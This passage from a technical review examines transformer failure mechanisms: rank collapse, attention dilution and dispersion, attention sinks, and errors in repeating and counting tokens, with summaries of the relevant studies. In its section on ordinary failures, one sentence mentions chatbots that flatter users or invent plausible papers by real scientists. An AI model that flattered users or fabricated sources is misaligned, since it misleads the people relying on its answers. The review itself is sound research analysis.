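Cirrincione proves that normalisation preserves exact rank under mild conditions, and calls normalisation neutral in this sense. This is compatible with the example, because the matrices can have rank 2 at every layer and still approach rank 1 in the limit. The result therefore does not settle whether normalisation can keep tokens apart.

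**Masks.** Dong and colleagues' proof needs every token to attend to every other, as in BERT. It therefore doesn't cover GPT-style models, which have a causal mask. Wu and colleagues extended the result to any mask with one token that all the others can reach, directly or through intermediaries. Under the causal mask this is the first token, whose privileged place also matters in theories of position bias. Without normalisation, and with suitably bounded weights, the differences after t layers are at most

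C (1 − ε^r)^(t/r)

where C is a constant, ε is a lower limit on the attention weights that the mask permits, and r is the number of steps from the central token to the farthest one. For the causal mask r is 1. This is ordinary exponential convergence, and it can be very slow. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the last token divides its attention among all of them, so ε can be at most 0.001. After 100 layers the bound has fallen only to about 90 per cent of C. Masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens slow the convergence further, and Wu and colleagues confirmed this by stripping BERT down to its attention layers.

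### Clusters before the collapse

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski et al., 2023) describes the merging in more detail, treating normalised tokens as particles on a sphere and the layers as steps in time. Attention pulls the particles together, and nearby particles pull hardest. In the simplest version, where the query, key and value matrices all leave vectors unchanged, the particles eventually meet at a single point.

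Before the tokens all converge to a single point, they gather into several clusters, which can persist for a long time. A transformer has a limited number of layers, so this intermediate stage may be more relevant to it than the final point. The theory also predicts that the sum of exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens, where β controls how sharply attention concentrates, will rise steadily from layer to layer, because it is largest when all tokens coincide. Researchers can check this in a real model.

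Wu and colleagues consider the assumption about the value matrices strong. If these matrices leave vectors unchanged, every token attracts the others. In their example, the value matrix instead pushes the second token away from the first, and nothing prevents training from producing similar matrices.

### Four kinds of collapse

The literature uses the word "collapse" for several things that have different causes and need not occur together.

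| Kind of collapse | What happens | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse in depth | Token vectors align | As layers accumulate |
| Rank collapse in width | Token vectors align within one layer | As the text grows longer |
| Entropy collapse | Each token attends to very few others | During training |
| Near rank-one attention | The rows of an attention matrix become almost equal | Mostly in deeper layers |

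*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) identified the second kind by studying attention layers with random weights. In a long text, an untrained head spreads its attention fairly evenly, so every token receives nearly the same average. This shows in the attention matrix's singular values, the largest of which stays near 1 while the second shrinks like 2σ/√T for a text of T tokens, where σ depends on the scale of the random weights. If σ is 1, the second singular value is about 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000. The difference between the two values, called the spectral gap, therefore grows with the length of the text.

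Nait Saada and colleagues measure the effect with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Exact rank would not reveal the effect, because a random matrix almost always has full rank. The attention matrix for "dogs chase cats", for example, has an exact rank of 3 but a stable rank of only about 1.5. The theorem assumes that the input tokens are perpendicular to each other and of equal length, but untrained models from the BERT family showed the same gap on ordinary sentences. Subtracting 1/T from every attention weight removed the gap, and the stable rank then grew in proportion to the length of the text.

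In the same experiments, the stable rank still fell with depth when the attention matrix was replaced with the identity, so that no token received anything from another. Averaging can't have caused that fall. The paper attributes it to repeated multiplication by random matrices, which occurs in many kinds of network. The change to the attention weights slowed the collapse in depth but didn't stop it.

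In entropy collapse, a head's attention becomes concentrated on a few tokens, unlike the even attention of an untrained head. Entropy measures how spread out the attention weights are, so it is highest when a token attends equally to everything and zero when it attends to only one token. Zhai and colleagues described entropy collapse in 2023 as a source of unstable training.

Near rank-one attention is the easiest kind to confuse with rank collapse, because the same phrase can refer to either the attention matrix or the tokens. Suppose "dogs", "chase" and "cats" all give their full attention to "dogs". The attention matrix then has three identical rows and rank 1, and attention outputs (4, 0) for every token. Adding this to the residual stream gives (8, 0), (4, 4) and (12, 0). All three tokens have moved by the same amount, so the differences between them have not changed.

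In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) report finding many attention matrices close to rank one in trained models. They counted how many singular values were needed to reach 90 per cent of the sum of all the squared singular values, and averaged the count over 100 passages of 100 tokens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, every head in 22 of the last 24 layers had a count of about one. In Llama 3 8B, a newer model, about 500 of the 1,024 heads were close to rank one, though there may be no layer in which every head was. Often nearly all the weight was in a single column, usually the first, which means that the head had an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention while carrying little content.

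Sanyal and colleagues call a layer "lazy" if all its heads are like this. To test whether lazy layers had learned anything, they trained a 12-layer GPT-2, moved blocks of four layers into new four-layer models and trained those further. The final losses, which measure prediction error, were 3.22 for the model started from layers 1–4, 3.19 for layers 5–8, 3.23 for the lazy layers 9–12 and 3.25 for random weights. They describe the lazy layers as about as useful as random ones. But 3.23 is closer to 3.22 than to 3.25, so this experiment hardly separates the lazy layers from the non-lazy first four, though larger models gave clearer support for the claim that lazy layers learn little.

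They also trained a 24-layer version of GPT-2 XL, starting from the early layers of the 48-layer original, and it matched the original's loss. This is good evidence that the original wasted much of its depth. Wasted depth makes a model more expensive to run, but it doesn't by itself cause wrong answers.

### What trained models do

Dovonon and colleagues measured oversmoothing in three ways. From strictest to most relaxed, they tested whether all token vectors become equal, whether the angles between them shrink to zero, and whether their effective rank falls to 1. Effective rank is another way of counting directions that gives small ones less weight than large ones. To compute it, one divides the singular values by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares and raises e to that power. For the three-token attention matrix it is about 2.5. The choice of measure may matter less than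 it seems, since *KiteNorm* (2026), which measures the average alignment between tokens in trained networks, reports that other measures behave similarly in practice.

Most of the models Dovonon and colleagues tested process images. In four trained on the large ImageNet dataset, tokens became more alike with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a smaller image model, the representations became less smooth with depth by every measure. In the only language model, a version of BERT trained with limited computing power, smoothness fluctuated with depth.

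Wu and colleagues followed 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The tokens kept full rank, with even the smallest singular value well above zero, but the angles between them narrowed, crowding them into a small region. This crowding, called anisotropy, isn't necessarily harmful and can help with grouping similar texts. Dong and colleagues had already shown that removing the skip connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet turns the crowding into rapid collapse. However, this is a drastic change, because the remaining blocks then get inputs unlike any they received in training.

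Comparing trained models with random ones shows more clearly what the architecture contributes. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, scaled to match the size of the trained ones, tokens crowd together despite the skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward blocks. By the fifth layer, most pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The sum that should rise according to Geshkovski and colleagues' theory rises steadily in this model. It does not rise steadily in trained GPT-2, BERT or ALBERT, whatever the text or the value of β. The tokens in trained GPT-2 Large form more clusters, which are smaller and farther apart. The random model therefore behaves much as the theory predicts, while training produces weights that counteract the crowding.

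Even the random GPT-2 does not collapse completely, probably because each layer has its own weights and moves the tokens in a different direction. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, and with random weights its tokens soon occupy fewer than two effective dimensions.

ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, so the base version, which was trained with 12 applications, can also be run with 24 or more. The effective rank holds up until about the twelfth application and then falls. By about the twentieth, all the token representations coincide, and the output reduces to one or two repeated tokens. Rank collapse here affects the output just as the theory implies, but producing it took running the model far beyond its training depth, which ordinary users would never encounter.

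Low rank also does not necessarily mean that information has been lost. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked a smooth estimate of rank while small models learned eight tasks. In all 32 combinations of task and model size for which it compared layers, the estimate first fell, and it fell most in the last layers. Once a model had learned the task, the estimate recovered in the middle layers but stayed low in the final layer. Before the models could do the tasks, a simple classifier could extract the right answer from their vectors. A researcher who looked only at rank might therefore have mistaken normal learning for damage.

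### Collapse on purpose

None of these comparisons involved changing the rank of a working model's tokens and observing the effect. Hofmann and Mäder (2026) came closer in *Force without transmission*, by causing rank collapse during training and trying to undo it. They used very small language models, with 9 to 11 million parameters and 12 or 24 layers. In each block they multiplied the residual stream by a factor α before adding the block's output. They kept α at 1, its value in an ordinary transformer, for 1,500 training steps and then lowered it to 0.02 over the next 1,500.

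At 0.02 the networks collapsed. Their loss rose to about 7.6 nats, which means they typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,000, compared with roughly 1 in 300 for healthy networks. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone has a loss of 7.64 nats, so the collapsed networks had lost nearly everything they had learned about context. Their attention was almost uniform, which also distinguishes this condition from entropy collapse.

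The threshold was sharp. At α = 0.03, every 12-layer network kept its rank, but some 24-layer networks lost it, at least temporarily. The skip connection that produced the collapse was one-fiftieth as strong as an ordinary one.

Hofmann and Mäder then tried to repair the networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded more varied token vectors. None recovered, even when the term's training signal was about 9 per cent as strong as the main objective's, and stronger versions failed too. Measurements inside the networks suggest that they failed to recover because their query and key weights could barely learn. If all tokens carry the same vector, it makes no difference where a token attends, so these weights receive no training signal, as Noci and colleagues had derived for networks with random weights. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the signal reaching these weights was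 below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. The added term had most of its effect near the input, and the later blocks erased the variety it created.

Restoring the skip connection worked much better. All 18 networks regained their rank as α rose gradually back to 1, but only at values at least 12 times as high as the one at which they had collapsed. An immediate return to 0.1 was enough for only 7 of the 18, though all had been healthy at that value on the way down. Raising α to 0.3 immediately was enough for most of the 24-layer networks, but none of them recovered at that value after 500 or more further steps in the collapsed state.

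The predictions did not recover as fully as the rank. Every network that regained its rank after the skip connection was restored still finished with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than that of a healthy network at the same step. Hofmann and Mäder point out that some of this gap may be due to training time lost during the collapse. Even so, it is a problem for using rank as a measure of health, because a network can regain its rank and still predict less well. Weakening the skip connection also does damage beyond reducing rank. A healthy network evaluated at α = 0.02 without retraining has a loss of 24 to 59, far higher than that of the collapsed networks.

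Collapse was hard to produce with the skip connection intact. Very strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, didn't cause it in any of six runs, and neither did unusually large starting weights in 18 more. A burst of training at 16 times the normal learning rate lowered the rank within ten updates, but all eight networks regained it without intervention. At 32 times, none had regained it by the end of the experiment, though their rank was still rising. In these networks, lasting collapse followed from removing almost all of the skip connection, which ordinary models keep. The networks are thousands of times smaller than a commercial chatbot, however, and larger ones may behave differently.

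### Whether collapse explains any ordinary failure

None of this work traces a failure of a trained language model in ordinary use to rank collapse. The clear cases of collapse involve models run at a greater depth than they were trained at, models without their skip connections, or models with random weights.

*ShiftRAG* (2026) has perhaps the closest candidate. It examined Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as retrieval encoders, which turn texts into vectors so that a search system can find relevant ones. In the later layers, the tokens became more alike, and their effective rank fell or stayed low. *ShiftRAG* calls this rank collapse and argues that it can remove distinctions that retrieval needs. However, retrieval is a different task from writing text, and the small models also had a low rank in their late layers after learning their tasks successfully. Further training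 on retrieval and generation together strengthened the late-layer collapse in Mistral 7B, and the architecture can't account for that change because it stayed the same.

The symptoms of rank collapse also don't match the familiar failures of language models. A collapsed model makes the same prediction everywhere and can't use context, whereas a chatbot has to use context skilfully to flatter its user or invent a plausible paper by a real scientist. Full rank collapse could explain such behaviour only if the model could still write fluent, relevant sentences after losing the distinctions between tokens.

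A milder form of oversmoothing is harder to rule out. Two tokens might end up too close together for later layers to separate, while the other tokens stay distinct. In a long text, this would barely change the average similarity or the effective rank, so most of the measurements above could miss it.

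## Attention dilution, and failures at repeating and counting words

Attention dilution comes from adding text, unlike rank collapse, which comes from adding layers. The average token gets less attention in a longer text, but a passage can still keep most of the attention if its scores are far enough above the rest. The required gap can be calculated from the softmax formula.

### The dilution bound

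Take a passage of P tokens, such as a system prompt, in a text of n tokens. Suppose that a head's scores for the n tokens differ by at most D, and call the lowest score m. The passage then contributes at most P · exp(m + D) to the sum of exponentials, while the whole text contributes at least n · exp(m). Dividing the passage's contribution by the total cancels m, so its share of the attention is at most

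P · e^D / n

A slightly tighter bound comes from giving the passage the highest score allowed and every other token the lowest:

P / (P + (n − P) · e^(−D))

With P = 1 and D = 2B, this is the earlier bound for a single token. The table applies both versions to a 500-token passage in a text of 50,000 tokens.

| Spread of scores, D | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
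| 4.6 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 5.7 | 299% | 75% |
| 17 | 24 million % | over 99.99% |

From a spread of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of n/P, the simple bound exceeds 100 per cent and is vacuous.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the spread in two open Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over all heads was 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. Individual heads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 32.74 in the larger one. For a head with a typical spread, the bound allows a 500-token passage to keep up to about three quarters of the attention in a text of 50,000 tokens. The actual share may be far lower and has to be measured.

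### Why attention disperses in the end

The bound tends to zero only if D stays fixed while n grows. Veličković and colleagues proved that a model can't stop the bound from tending to zero by producing ever more extreme scores for longer texts. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors entering its first layer come from a finite set. Attention averages vectors, so its output stays within the range of its inputs. A feed-forward block is a continuous function, so it turns one bounded range into another. The vectors at every layer therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text, and so do the scores, which are dot products of such vectors. Their statement of the result leaves out residual connections, but the argument still holds with them because the sum of two bounded vectors is bounded.

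It follows that every token's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n in every head that attends to the whole text. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. The text may have to be very long before this happens. The simple bound guarantees that no token has more than a tenth of the attention once n exceeds 10 · e^D, which is about 3,000 tokens for the average head in Gemma 2B and about 26 million for its sharpest head.

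The weights also limit D, which can't exceed twice the product of the largest singular values of the query and key matrices and the lengths of the longest vectors involved. A model can therefore sharpen its attention by learning larger weights, though Veličković and colleagues warn that large weights encourage overfitting.

They also tested whether dispersion goes along with mistakes by training a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The network was right 98.6 per cent of the time with 16 items, 81.3 per cent with 256, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384. The head's attention also became more spread out as the sets grew.

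Then they sharpened the softmax whenever the weights were too evenly spread, without retraining the network. Accuracy with 1,024 items rose only from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent, a smaller gain than one would expect if dispersion were the main problem. But sharpening can help only when the right item already has one of the highest scores, and in large sets a wrong item sometimes scores higher. The same change helped more in Gemma 2B, which was trained further with the change in place and improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks.

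### How fast the scores would have to grow

One remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor β that increases with the length of the text. If the most relevant token's score exceeds every other token's by g, this multiplication makes its exponential e^(βg) times as large as each of the others. With about n other tokens, its share of the attention stays steady only if e^(βg) grows as fast as n. Setting β to (log n)/g achieves this.

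Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, turned this into a theorem about a sharp threshold. In their simplest model, each token scores 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and the factor is γ log n. The threshold is γ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1/2, for example, the threshold is 2, and in a text of 10,000 tokens the weight that each token gives itself is

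- about 1 per cent for γ = 1,
- about 50 per cent for γ = 2,
- about 99 per cent for γ = 3.

Below the threshold, each token receives almost exactly the same average as every other token. Above it, attention returns each token nearly unchanged and moves no information. A residual connection weakens the effect but does not remove it. Suppose the tokens have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, and the residual connection is at full strength. In the limit of a long text, one layer raises the similarity to 0.8 below the threshold and to 0.64 at the threshold, and leaves it at 0.5 above the threshold.

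Several methods in use already include such a factor. According to Chen and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen models and two other designs multiply the attention scores by a constant times log n, and YaRN, a technique for extending a model's context, uses (log n)².

A competing analysis by Giorlandino and Goldt in 2025 puts the threshold at √(log n). The thresholds differ because the two analyses make different assumptions about the scores. Chen and colleagues assume that the gaps between scores stay about the same size as the text grows. Giorlandino and Goldt draw the scores from a bell curve, where the highest of n scores gets further above the average as n increases, so less multiplication is needed. Between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, log n grows by 67 per cent and its square root by 29 per cent. Which assumption suits a trained model depends on the model's scores. Chen and colleagues' experiments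 can't settle this, because they used artificial vectors in a single layer, with identity matrices in place of trained weights.

### Long texts that become indistinguishable

Dispersion causes particular trouble for texts that consist mostly of one repeated token. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens of instructions followed by a row of ones, and a head attends evenly to every token. Together, 10 ones get 33.3 per cent of its attention and 11 get 35.5 per cent, but 1,000 ones get 98.039 per cent and 1,001 get 98.041 per cent. Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 98 per cent are about 0.4 percentage points apart. The shares for 1,000 and 1,001 ones round to the same number, so a model relying on this head alone couldn't tell the two rows apart.

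Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compared a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the text gets longer, the last-layer vectors of the two final tokens become arbitrarily similar, so the model must eventually make the same prediction for both texts. They call this representational collapse, which differs from rank collapse, where the vectors of tokens within a single text become alike. The theorem assumes that positional information fades with distance, which isn't true of every model.

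In Gemma 7B, the vectors for two rows of ones, one a single digit longer than the other, became so similar that the number format could almost no longer represent the difference when the rows were only about 50 digits long. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly as length increased. When the task was to copy a row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

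Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of the leading models. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, and much better when given a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one. The hint contains no information about the digits, so the model must have been able to retrieve the zero with a different prompt. On counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far its most common answer. Barbero and colleagues suspect it was estimating instead of counting.

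They attribute the advantage of early tokens to over-squashing, the loss of information when many inputs must pass through a narrow channel, here the final token's vector. In the three-token example, information from "dogs" can reach "cats" through two attention layers by three paths. It can move to "cats" in the first layer, move there in the second, or go through "chase". Information from "chase" has two paths to "cats", and information that starts at "cats" has one. If both layers apply only the attention matrix given earlier, the final vector for "cats" contains 44 per cent "dogs", 50 per cent "chase" and 6 per cent "cats". After a single layer, the shares are 25, 50 and 25 per cent.

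Their theorem limits how strongly the final vector can respond to a change in token i. The limit is a constant times the sum, over all paths from token i to the final token, of the product of the weights along each path. The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the input and that normalisation divides by a constant. The residual connection adds 1 to the weight of each step from a token to itself, which keeps the limit for the last token from shrinking as layers are added. Early tokens therefore have the advantage of more paths to the final token, but the theorem doesn't imply that the model must ignore late ones.

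### Attention sinks

An attention head's softmax weights sum to 1 even when the head has nothing relevant to retrieve. In trained models, much of the weight then goes to the first token, making it an attention sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that sinks matter for fluent text, and that they store surplus attention while contributing little to a head's output.

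Yona and colleagues then traced how a sink forms in Llama 2 7B. The model encodes only relative positions, which do not directly identify the first token. Heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its output differs from that of later tokens. A single neuron in the following feed-forward block is enough to separate first tokens from later ones.

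In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to this mark by adding very large numbers to the first token's residual stream. Later layers then give the token most of their attention. Yona and colleagues call these neurons sink neurons, and also found them in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, always in an early layer.

Dilution can still matter when a sink makes the bound vacuous. Suppose a sink takes 80 per cent of a head's attention in a text of 50,000 tokens, and all the other scores lie within 2 of each other. The sink's high score pushes D above 12, so the bound rules out almost nothing. But the other tokens share the remaining 20 per cent, and applying the bound to them alone shows that a 500-token passage gets at most 1.5 per cent of the head's total attention.

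### Repeating one word

Models can switch early from a repeated word to unrelated text. Pythia 12B, an older open model, followed 50 repetitions of "as" with an explanation of 3D printing. Researchers first described the problem in 2023, in ChatGPT and other models. Yona and colleagues connect it to attention sinks.

They begin with a theorem that relies on dilution. Take a fixed prefix of k tokens, followed by n copies of a word. Positional encodings of the usual kind affect only queries and keys, so in the first layer all the copies have the same value vector, v. By the dilution bound, the prefix gets at most k · e^D / n of the last copy's attention, and the rest returns v. If no value vector is longer than r, the attention output differs from v by at most

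2rk · e^D / n

A word with nothing before it attends only to itself and receives exactly v. As n grows, the last copy in the long row therefore becomes indistinguishable from a lone word. The feed-forward block can magnify the remaining difference by only a limited factor, and the same reasoning extends to any fixed number of layers.

This bound is also loose. With a 10-token prefix and a spread of 5.7, it limits the prefix's share to less than 100 per cent only after about 3,000 repetitions. Yona and colleagues therefore measured the convergence directly. In Llama 2, the first attention layer's output for a repeated word came close to its output for the word alone within 500 repetitions.

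The first layer marks a token as first if it looks as if it could attend only to itself, so the layer also marks the repeated words. The sink neurons fire for these words, the words' vectors become very large, and later layers give them the attention normally reserved for the first token. In the four models tested, this took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

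Switching off the sink neurons removed the unusually large vectors, both for the real first token and for the repeated words, which is good evidence that these neurons produce the sinks. To repair the failure, Yona and colleagues made a narrower change. They recorded the sink neuron's activity at the second token of the text, where it is normally low, and imposed that value at every later position, so that only the first token could become a sink. They present examples of the repaired outputs and measure the side effects on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

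| Test | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral did slightly worse on all five tests, and Llama 1 lost almost two points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

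This is one of the more complete explanations linking architecture to behaviour, because it includes a theorem, a measurement of the predicted convergence, identified neurons and an intervention. A placebo control, such as fixing the activity of another neuron with an equally large output, would strengthen it.

The theorem is only part of the explanation. It applies to every word, yet repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't create sinks in Llama 2. Llama 2 was also the only model studied whose first layer detects first tokens in this particular way. And the repair didn't change the softmax, the mask or the positional encoding. The architecture makes a long repetition resemble a first token, but the failure also depends on trained neurons that respond to that resemblance. It remains unclear why the unrelated text sometimes contains memorised training data.

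### Counting ten apples

Representational collapse seems a natural explanation for errors in counting repeated words, since each extra word changes the final vector a little less than the one before. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested this by asking five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly.

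Venkatesh used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from a model's internal numbers, and found that the count was still present inside all three failing models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes predicted the number of repetitions with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect prediction) at every layer after the initial word vectors. In the other two models, R² stayed at or above 0.93 around the depth where the wrong answer took hold.

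In the failing condition, attention was spread nearly evenly over the ten words. Its entropy averaged between 2.04 and 2.17, depending on the model, out of a maximum of 2.30, and was almost the same when "banana" replaced one "apple". Venkatesh takes this as evidence against attention collapse, which is right if collapse means concentration. But dispersion predicts nearly even attention, so the measurement isn't evidence against dispersion.

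To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top-ranked number was 12 until a feed-forward block seven eighths of the way through the network changed it to 8. The other two failing models had similar blocks at a similar depth.

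Removing the block in the 1B model never corrected a wrong count. The answer stayed at 8 for lists of nine, ten and eleven apples, and went from 8 to 16 for lists of twelve and fifteen. For eight apples, where 8 was right, it became 7. Before the block, the leading number was 12 for every list from seven to fifteen apples, so the block wasn't overwriting a number that changed with the length of the list. The vector contained the count, but the model was already failing to convert it into the right number before the block.

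In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average over lists of different words, and the answers came closer to the correct counts. The model now answered correctly for nine and eleven apples, but gave 11 for ten and 13 for twelve.

Small changes to the list greatly affected the models' answers. Putting commas between the words corrected the count in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B but not in Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three, answered 8 for ten repetitions of "cat" or "the", and 10 for ten repetitions of the digit 1. The softmax formula is the same for "cat" and "1", so this difference must come from training.

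These results undermine the use of the collapse theorem to explain why these models miscount ten apples, because the information supposedly lost was still there. They don't refute the theorem itself, which concerns what happens as a text grows without limit. At ten words, the toy calculation above still gave clearly different shares for neighbouring counts. The results don't show what happens with a thousand apples.

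The study is small. Venkatesh did most of the internal analysis on one prompt per condition and fitted the probes for repeated words to only 13 lists, of 3 to 15 words. Each extra apple also made the prompt one token longer, so a probe might have detected the prompt's length instead of the number of apples. A model could work out the number from the length without counting the apples.

### The same question in larger models

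In a larger study, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They gave seven open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 different items. Accuracy on lists of common English words ranged from 30 per cent for OLMo 2 32B to 86 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B.

The errors do not match the pattern expected from dilution, which should make them increase steadily with length and look much alike in every model. Qwen2.5 32B counted ten common words correctly every time but eleven only 5 per cent of the time, because it tended to replace odd counts with a nearby even number. Gemma 2 27B also did worse on odd counts, Llama 3.1 70B counted too low, and OLMo favoured a few mid-range numbers.

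All seven models counted lists of random character strings more accurately than lists of common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against any explanation in which more tokens mean less attention for each item. Ait Hou and colleagues note that random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't rule out every such explanation.

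When the models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled counts. The errors seem to arise late, when the model turns its internal representation of the count into an answer. But no single repair worked across the models. Reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma, although Gemma made the same kind of mistake. In Qwen2.5 32B, the same change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

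### What current models still get wrong

Newer models mostly count short lists correctly. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 counted the items in lists of up to 20 with 78 per cent accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96 per cent at 4 billion and 100 per cent at 9 billion and above.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters exactly. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but often stopped too early or ran on too long when the string contained long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 answered with 79,984 characters. The task combines repeating with counting, since the model has to stop after the right number of letters. A model that can run code could use it to count the letters, but Barbero and colleagues point out that it may first have to copy the string into the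 program.

Guo and colleagues offer a theorem that addresses part of this problem. When a computer repeatedly adds the same small number at limited precision, rounding eventually stops the total from changing. A model that computes its attention sums this way then makes the same prediction however many more copies of the token arrive, so it can't both reproduce a long enough run of the token and stop at the end. The theorem covers models with no positional encoding, or with one that only adds a term to the attention scores that becomes constant at long distances. It doesn't cover the rotary encodings common today.

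It is also far too loose to explain a failure at 300 letters. The guaranteed threshold is at least 2^p tokens per layer for p-bit numbers, or more than two million tokens for 32 layers and 16-bit numbers.

Their training experiments are more informative. Most positional encodings only change how attention is distributed, which has little effect among identical tokens because they all return the same value vector. Guo and colleagues instead rotated the value vectors and the outputs, so that the vector a head returns encodes the distance to its source. Four heads encoded the distance from a marker as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. A distance of 23, for example, becomes 3, 2, 1 and 10, and no two distances below 5,005 share the same four remainders.

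They trained two-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, many highly repetitive. At 2,000 letters, models with the rotated values copied every test string perfectly, including the end marker. Models of the same size, trained on the same mix of strings but with the rotations applied to queries and keys, copied none perfectly. On strings of a single repeated letter, these models predicted every letter correctly but then failed to stop.

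The models with rotated values were also nearly perfect at lengths absent from their training, up to 5,000 letters. Their accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply just beyond 5,005 letters, where the remainders start to repeat. Changing the architecture removed the failure up to that point and made it possible to predict where it would return. The models are tiny and can only copy, so whether the same change would help a large language model is still untested.

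## Position bias and neglect of the middle of a long text

The failures in the previous section came from adding text. A model can also fail because of where the important sentence is, even when the length of the text stays the same. In the best-known case, called the lost-in-the-middle effect, a model uses a fact well when it is near the beginning or end of the context and badly when it is in between.

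### The original finding

The name comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. Each model received that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 others that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. Liu and colleagues then changed only the position of the right paragraph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 paragraphs in total.

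| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the paragraph containing the answer was in the middle of the text than when it was given no paragraphs at all. But for Claude-1.3 and MPT, scores at the best and worst positions differed by less than five points.

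Liu and colleagues also asked models to find the value paired with a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent at its worst position. GPT-3.5-Turbo got every answer right when the question appeared both before and after the list. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the model can use the question while processing the pairs only if the question comes first. Repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

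Some of their comparisons give evidence about the cause. Flan-UL2 has an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, and its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant information when texts were no longer than those in its training. On longer texts, its accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve. The 7B Llama 2 model was more accurate only when the information was near the end of the text, while the 13B and 70B models were more accurate when it was near either end. All three have the same causal mask, so the mask alone can't determine the shape of the curve.

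### Newer models

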